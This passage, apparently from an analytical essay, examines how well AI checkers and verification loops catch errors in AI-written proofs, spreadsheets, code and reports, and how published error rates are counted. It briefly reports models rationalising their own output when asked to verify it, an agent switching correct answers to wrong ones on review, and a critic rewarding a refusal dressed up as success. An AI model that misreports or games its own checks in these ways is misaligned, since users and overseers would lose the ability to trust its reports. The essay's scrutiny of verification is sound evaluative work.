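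A stronger version of Aletheia did better in February 2026 on First Proof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had recently solved in their own research but not yet published. Google ran two versions, and both returned answers to the same six problems. For each problem, a majority of experts judged at least one of the two answers correct, so the headline result is six out of six. But only 9 of the 12 answers were correct. Aletheia's checker had approved all 12, so experts had to identify the three wrong ones.

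Feng and colleagues also gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation. The comparison favours Aletheia because selecting from its successes excluded any problems that only Deep Think could have solved.

### Separating suspicion from confirmation

When valid proofs are rare, even a fairly good checker leaves experts with many wrong ones to read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a checker designed for this situation to catch as many wrong proofs as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

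OSVerify divides checking between two agents, on the theory that judging a suspected error is easier than finding one. The proposer looks for possible errors. It reads the whole proof, splits it in two, and usually splits each part again, searching every piece in turn. It keeps the full proof in view because a passage can look wrong out of context. The validator receives one suspected error at a time and judges 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one suspected error reaches a set threshold.

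Nie and colleagues compared this with voting, in which the same model judges the entire proof 16 times. They used older and weaker models to imitate problems too hard for a checker to judge reliably. The table gives the catch rates for one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, with at most 5% false alarms.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
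| Hard2Verify (difficult competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

How much reading these checks spare human experts depends on how rare valid proofs are. If one proof in ten is valid and the research figures apply, experts would read about seven proofs for each valid one after voting, and about five after OSVerify.

The absolute catch rates are probably too high, because Nie and colleagues set the threshold using the valid proofs in the test set itself. Each set had only 35 to 50 valid proofs, so a 5% limit on false alarms allowed one or two. Voting had the same advantage, so the comparison between the methods is more reliable than either figure alone. In the Putnam set, the valid proofs were official solutions and the invalid ones came from language models, so a trained validator may have learned partly to recognise who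 wrote a proof. On the research problems, training added only 4.3 points.

The catch rate for voting rose with the number of votes, then levelled off. OSVerify did better on the research problems than voting with the same number of tokens, but it too gained little from splitting proofs more than twice. Its validator also can't confirm an error that the proposer didn't flag. On Hard2Verify this accounted for nearly all the misses, about 25 of the 163 wrong proofs.

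*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes two cases in which OSVerify, which Liu helped to develop, found errors that other AI reviewers had missed. The first case involved an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra had reviewed the draft in twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that affected three places. In the second case, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted proof that Codex had reviewed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it.

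If each of the twelve reviews of the Manin draft had had an independent 20% chance of catching the error, there would have been a 93% chance that at least one caught it. A shared blind spot is therefore more likely than bad luck. However, the developers naturally report cases in which their system succeeded, and these cases don't show how many errors OSVerify missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

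### Errors in linked results

A false acceptance does more damage when other results depend on it. Danus, another system that Liu describes, assigns parts of a problem to several agents, and a checker decides which of their lemmas enter a shared record. Other agents can then build on those lemmas without proving them again. In one run the record grew to 3,157 lemmas, of which the final proof used 499, in chains up to 54 steps long. If each accepted lemma independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a proof that used 499 of them would have a 39% chance of containing at least one wrong lemma. Some errors would be easy to repair, but a loop that builds long proofs needs a much lower false-accept rate than one that answers separate questions. Danus limits the damage by recording which lemmas depend on which, so withdrawing one also removes everything built on it.

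On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and therefore a construction that the other two used.

It is unclear what checks the three had passed. Liu writes that about half of the 722 were unverified at release. The three almost certainly lacked a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, because Lean would normally reject an argument broken by a sign error. They may have gone through several rounds of review by language models or none, so they don't show how many rounds an error can survive.

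The three withdrawals among the 722 manuscripts count only errors that someone noticed within a day and that OpenAI considered too serious to correct in place, so they do not give an error rate of 0.4%. All three stem from the same mistake, so they are not independent failures. OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts within days. The 722 manuscripts are also a selection, since the model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

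Nie and colleagues found many more mistakes when they ran OSVerify, this time with a leading model, on 11 preprints in which OpenAI claimed to solve central problems. Every preprint contained a nontrivial mistake, which experts confirmed. According to Liu, OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes. The main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after correction, so the error rate in this small sample is 100% if any nontrivial mistake counts and zero if only a false main result counts.

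### Lean as the checker

Lean removes most of the uncertainty about whether a proof's reasoning is sound. A Lean proof states the theorem and every step of the argument as code, and a small core program accepts it only if each step follows from the rules of logic. For a given formal statement, Lean accepts practically no invalid proofs, so repeated checks are unnecessary. A rejection is also more useful than a language model's opinion, because Lean identifies the step that failed.

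The difficulty moves to translating the original theorem into Lean, because Lean can't check whether the two statements mean the same thing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, measured how often this translation goes wrong in theoretical computer science. They built a system in which one agent translates theorems and others prove them, and tested the translator on 143 problems. Nearly all of its Lean statements compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well formed, but only about 57% to 62% kept the original meaning, depending on the model.

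These figures describe translations, not finished proofs, and were measured after the system had tried to catch such mistakes itself. Once a statement compiles, the translating agent compares it with the source and revises it if the assumptions, the conclusion or the order of "for every" and "there exists" has changed, so a language model is again checking its own work. However, the agents that build the proof can't alter the main theorem to make it easier. They can split it into smaller claims only after Lean has confirmed that those claims together imply the theorem.

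The results on the Erdős problems suggest that even a perfect proof checker would let many wrong answers through. If Lean could have checked all 200 classified answers, with each problem translated as Aletheia understood it, it would have rejected the 137 flawed proofs and accepted the 63 valid ones. But 50 of those 63 answered the wrong question, so the error rate among delivered answers, judged by what Erdős meant, would have fallen only from 93.5% to 79%.

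In practice, Lean could not have checked many of those answers, because mathematicians have formalised only a tiny part of the literature on which research proofs rely. Problem statements can also be too vague to translate into Lean with confidence. For example, *Aristotle*, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, was involved in solving Erdős problem 728. The problem's wording on Bloom's site was vague at the time, and it was unclear what Erdős had intended. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own with no earlier solution in the literature.

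A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial. The proof factorised *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was wrong.

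Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order using derivatives of another function up to four orders higher. The closest result in the Lean code needs derivatives up to five orders higher, so its bound is weaker, and its proof is slightly different. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean code establishes the theorem it states, but a reader who wants to use the stronger lemma elsewhere has to check its written proof.

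They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, so no translator can always be faithful. An operator can't infer from this worst-case result how often a particular translator will fail. To measure that, someone who understands the original problem has to compare a sample of translations with their sources, as when measuring any other checker.

### What expert grading can establish

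Most of the error rates for research proofs come from experts who graded the results after the loop had finished. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. OpenAI had considered six of its First Proof solutions highly likely to be correct. Mathematicians soon found a flaw in one, and according to Feng and colleagues, experts regard the other five as correct. Experts can also notice when a valid proof answers the wrong question or repeats a known result, which Lean or a language model checking the logic might miss.

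The mathematicians who graded Aletheia's work on the Erdős problems examined only the 212 approved answers, not the attempts at the other 488 problems. Their grades measure the error rate among the approved answers, but not how many correct proofs the checker rejected or how much each round of revision helped. Many of those who did the initial grading were not specialists in the relevant field, and the team accepted the risk of some less reliable judgements to narrow the pool quickly. A few of the 137 answers marked as flawed may therefore have been valid.

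Specialists can also disagree about whether a proof is correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to Erdős problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected that it called an important step standard without proving it, and they still disagreed after debating it. On one of the First Proof problems, five of seven experts accepted Aletheia's solution. Disagreement on this scale hardly matters when two-thirds of the answers are flawed, but if a loop brought its error rate down to 2%, the measured rate could depend more on how strict the graders were than on how well the loop worked.

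## Loops in coding and business systems

Mathematicians have individually graded the answers from several proof-writing loops. Few businesses can afford that, so most published figures for loops in commercial use come from the companies that built them. These figures range from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to catching more than 90% of errors, and much of the difference depends on who counted the errors.

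### The checking loop in Leni

Leni is an AI business analyst that works with spreadsheets, documents and presentations. Dastidar, who founded the company behind it, tested its production version on three public benchmarks in March and April 2026. The most informative was SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks. A task counts as solved only if every cell in the answer area matches a reference file, so the score doesn't depend on the loop's own checker.

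| Configuration | Tasks solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a minimal prompt | 321 | 80.25% |
| Leni without the checking loop | 359 | 89.75% |
| Leni with the checking loop | 365 | 91.25% |

The whole system scored 11 points higher than the bare model, but the checking loop accounted for only 1.5 of them. The other 9.5 came from better instructions and the rest of the software around the model. The 9.5 figure is less certain because the bare model's score comes from a public leaderboard rather than a run under the same conditions.

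The loop gives the checker information that the generator lacked. The generator, Claude Opus 4.6, writes formulas into a workbook through a Python library that can't calculate them, so it doesn't see their results. After it saves the file, LibreOffice, a free office suite, recalculates every formula. Separate code reads the resulting values, and a small model with about 4 billion parameters compares them with the task. If the small model finds a discrepancy, the generator makes a targeted fix and the loop repeats, for at most two iterations. The six rescued tasks all had faults that appeared only after recalculation, mostly formulas whose results differed from what the generator had assumed. Recalculation can't reveal that a formula answers a question the user didn't ask, so the small model has to judge that.

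The loop ran on 397 of the 400 tasks.

| | Workbook correct | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker passed it | 357 | 32 |
| Checker flagged it | 0 | 8 (6 repaired) |

The checker therefore caught 20% of the wrong workbooks, and the generator fixed 75% of those. By the repair formula, a loop with these rates would lower the error rate in the running example only from 20% to 17%. The loop repaired six of the 41 failures, or 15%, which is about what a first round of review achieved in the experiments that counted errors round by round.

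The checker missed far more errors than the generator failed to repair. It passed 32 wrong workbooks, while the generator left two of the eight detected errors unfixed. Dastidar estimates that better detection could add up to 8 points and better repair at most half a point. Gaining the full 8 points would require the generator to fix every newly detected error. If it fixed 75% of them, as it did with the first eight, the gain would be 6 points.

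In 26 tasks the generator changed its workbook during the first iteration and went on to a second, although the checker flagged only eight. This is hard to reconcile with the table, and Dastidar doesn't explain the other 18 tasks. If the generator made some of those changes in response to unfounded comments on correct workbooks, the checker did raise false alarms, even if they did no lasting damage.

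Dastidar also replaced the small model with Claude Opus 4.6 for comparing the recalculated values with the task, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Missing information can't explain the drop, because the recalculation step stayed the same. Dastidar attributes it to a model's tendency to rationalise cells it has just written when asked to verify them. But the small model was also trained specifically for this comparison, and the experiment didn't include a general model from another company, which would have separated the effect of independence from that of training. The small model isn't fully independent either, since its training examples came partly from Claude Opus 4.6.

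The drop could also be due to chance, because each version ran only once. If eight rescues were divided at random between two runs, the split would be six to two or more uneven 29% of the time.

Checking contributed more on BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that contain invented facts or methods. Leni breaks each question into claims and judges them before it answers. Correct rejections rose from 87% to 97% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 91% to 98% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a panel of three AI judges. Leni refused none of 100 difficult but legitimate questions. On this benchmark, Leni only has to detect the invented content, not repair it, because rejecting the question is the correct answer.

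On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research tasks, Leni solved 75.2%, compared with an estimated 60% for a model with basic tools. The loop accounts for only about one point of that difference, and the estimate is rough. The company earlier reported 77.6%, but Dastidar regraded the stored answers and found that this figure was based on the best of several attempts on some tasks and a single attempt on others.

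### Why OpenAI's code reviewer leaves some faults unreported

OpenAI's code reviewer is an agent that comments on faults in proposed software changes and leaves the developer to decide what to do about them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that they accepted some missed faults in return for fewer false alarms because developers bypass a reviewer that is slow or often wrong. A reviewer that finds 60% of faults and that developers always read will lead to more repairs than one that finds 90% but that they read only half the time.

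They want the reviewer to make only comments whose expected benefit exceeds their cost. If *p* is the chance that a comment is correct, *S* the cost it saves when it is, *V* the cost of verifying it and *F* the damage from a false alarm, the value of a comment is

$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F.$$

Suppose verifying a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment that would save an hour of later work if correct is worth making when its chance of being correct is above 21%. If it would save only ten minutes, the chance has to be above 75%. The reviewer should therefore report a possible security hole on much weaker evidence than a minor inefficiency.

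OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses to train models to write code. These checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less because no developer has to read them. A generate-and-verify loop falls between the two cases, because no developer has to read its false alarms, but they can lead the generator to break correct code.

A better-equipped reviewer can reduce both missed faults and false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 open the whole code base and run programs, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Special training improved it further.

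Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% on changes written by people. These rates are only a rough guide to how many comments were correct, because a developer can ignore a sound comment or follow a mistaken one. They also don't measure how many faults the reviewer missed, including any in the 64% of Codex's changes that it didn't comment on.

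Checking can take much less computation than generating, because one well-chosen test may be enough to show that a change is wrong, while writing a correct change may require searching through many possible solutions. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer different computing budgets and measured how many known faults it found. The reviewer found a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the generator's tokens. A bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms.

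The reviewer found fewer of the known faults in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and its performance on Codex's code dropped faster as the budget shrank. The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model, so shared blind spots may partly explain this, but the faults in Codex's code may also have been harder to find.

An earlier reviewing model found the known faults in this test, and people then confirmed them. The test therefore leaves out any fault that every version of the reviewer misses, so the true recall is probably lower. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer accepted changes now need later bug fixes. That would be better evidence, because it includes faults the reviewer missed, but they give no figures and no comparison with similar teams without the reviewer.

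### Withholding records without correcting them

A developer can overrule the code reviewer, but a system that processes thousands of records automatically must deliver or withhold each one. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compares six kinds of additional check for such a system. Voting and self-correction only identified doubtful records, which the system then withheld, so they did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks, ordinary programs that always give the same verdict on the same record, did better than paid models.

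An operator who looks only at the accuracy of delivered records can mistake withheld errors for corrected ones. *Dealing with Hallucinations* describes a small experiment in which several models double-checked one another, and reports that accuracy rose from about 85% to about 99% when people reviewed roughly 25% of cases. If the 99% is the accuracy of the cases that needed no review, 1,000 cases would divide as follows.

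| | Accuracy of delivered answers | Yield | Correct answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no checking | 85% | 100% | 850 |
| Several models, doubtful cases withheld | 99% | 75% | about 740 |
| Several models, people resolve every doubtful case correctly | over 99% | 100% | about 990 |

The models alone give about 110 fewer correct answers than before. The improvement in the last row comes from the reviewers, who have to resolve 250 cases, more than 100 of which were already correct.

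Such checks can't add correct records, so the system can deliver only as many as the first extraction got right. InfoQ therefore recommends improving extraction before adding checks, and judging a system by its yield as well as its accuracy. It also recommends replacing generation with a lookup where possible. For example, a program that looks up a supplier's tax number in a register doesn't need to generate it, so there are fewer errors for a checker to catch.

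### Two systems that report much larger gains

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a financial analysis system intercepts over 90% of errors before a user sees them. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) reports that a document-writing system gained 14.7 points per revision cycle and took 4.3 cycles on average. Both figures look far better than Leni's, but they are based on different ways of counting errors.

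| Evaluation | Main figure | Who judged the work | How an error that the checker missed is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dastidar | 15% of failing spreadsheets repaired | A benchmark's reference files | As a failure |
| Trębacz and colleagues | 52.7% of comments led to a change | Developers | Not at all |
| Vijayaraghavan and colleagues | 92.1% of sessions successful | The loop's critics, then the user | As a success, unless the user noticed it |
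| Waites | 14.7 points gained per cycle | The loop's own critic | Not at all |

In Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' system, one agent plans the analysis and sets the criteria for success, and the user approves the plan. Other agents write and run the code. Critic agents, which use models from different companies than the agents that write the code, check the code, the charts and the final result, and any critic can send the work back. The researchers sorted 522 sessions from ordinary use by outcome.

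| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed every critic at the first attempt | 130 |
| Resolved after the code or chart critic sent work back | 344 |
| Resolved after the final critic sent work back | 7 |
| Passed every critic, but the user rejected the result | 41 |

The 92.1% includes the 130 sessions in which the critics found nothing wrong. In the 392 sessions where a critic intervened, the loop reached a result the user accepted 351 times, or 89.5%. Even this figure doesn't measure the share of errors the critics caught, because a wrong analysis that the user accepted counts as a success, and correct work that a critic sent back counts as an intercepted error once it passes. A critic that rejected three-quarters of first drafts at random and passed every second attempt would also seem to intercept 90% of errors if users accepted nine in ten of the results. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues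 acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms.

They also model the critics as independent and multiply the failure rates of successive stages, which gives 7.8%, almost exactly the share of sessions that users rejected (41 of 522). But they measured each rate only on the sessions that earlier stages had left unresolved, so apart from rounding, the product has to equal that share, however strongly the critics' mistakes are correlated. The match is therefore no evidence that the critics are independent.

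The 41 rejections involved ambiguous requests, users' tastes, and unusual accounting conventions. As with the ambiguous Erdős problems, the critics lacked the information needed to catch these errors. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues call the rejection rate a practical floor for automatic checking, but it includes only the errors that users noticed.

Their one test against a known answer is more informative. The task was to match nine invoices with an expense report that contained a 40-dollar discrepancy. A single agent found the discrepancy in 6 of 10 attempts. The full system found it in 18 of 20 and delivered a wrong result in the other 2 after all its checks. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify five of its correct answers, it changed three to wrong ones. The trials repeated a single task and were so few that even the gap between the single agent and the full system could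 be chance.

Waites's system writes short documents from source material. A composer drafts the text, and a corroborator checks its claims against the sources and rejects any draft with unsupported claims. A critic without access to the sources then scores the remaining drafts from 0 to 100. The loop normally ends when a score reaches 85.

The 14.7 points per cycle come from this critic's scores on 98 of the 474 projects, and no outside reader graded the drafts. As with the counselling and photo-editing loops, such scores can rise even if the work doesn't improve, here because the loop continues until a score is high enough.

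Multiplying 14.7 points by 4.3 cycles gives 63 points, but the average rise from first to last score was only 24.9. One likely reason is that the corroborator rejects some drafts before they reach the critic, so those cycles have no score.

The corroborator classed 52% of 733 documents as containing fabrication. Coin tosses would give about the same split, so the figure doesn't support Waites's inference that the corroborator distinguishes good drafts from bad ones. Waites also describes six rejected drafts about the system's own features. Some of those features existed but were missing from the documentation. The corroborator had good reason to reject the claims, since the sources didn't support them, but the example shows that its verdicts measure support in the sources rather than truth.

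In another case, the critic gave high scores to responses that didn't fulfill the user's request. The user asked for a literature review, but the source was a search transcript with little more than titles, authors and snippets. The corroborator blocked an invented review. The critic gave 28 points to an accurate list of the papers, 85 to a refusal with four alternative proposals, and 92 to a version that presented the refusal as an institutional success. Refusing was better than inventing a review, but even the version that scored 92 didn't give the user a review.

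### What records of real work add

In real work the user makes mistakes too, but controlled experiments usually start with a well-defined question and count only the generator's mistakes. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) records who introduced, who caught and who fixed each error that a laboratory team corrected. In one case the human gave the agents the wrong data folder, and the lead agent noticed. In another the human said that no data had been collected, and the lead agent corrected this using the files on disk. The same participant made, caught and fixed the error in only 7% to 13% of corrections.

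In records of ordinary use of Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' system, 157 of the 392 sessions that needed corrections took one or two extra iterations, while 109 took six or more and accounted for 68% of the cost of all extra iterations. An average over a few benchmark tasks could easily hide this variation. These long runs also contrast with most of the controlled experiments, where improvement nearly stopped after the second round. But without ground truth, nobody can tell whether the later iterations corrected the analysis or only produced a version that the critics would accept.

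Such a record omits errors that nobody notices, as did the internal error rate of Rajput and colleagues' loop. If a system always uses its checker, its record also can't show what would have happened without the checker. An operator could measure this by skipping the checker in a random share of low-risk sessions and having experts grade a sample of results from both groups, without telling them which had been checked. None of the four evaluations includes such a trial on users' own work. Dastidar's comes closest, because it scores the system with and without its loop against outside answers, but it uses benchmark tasks.
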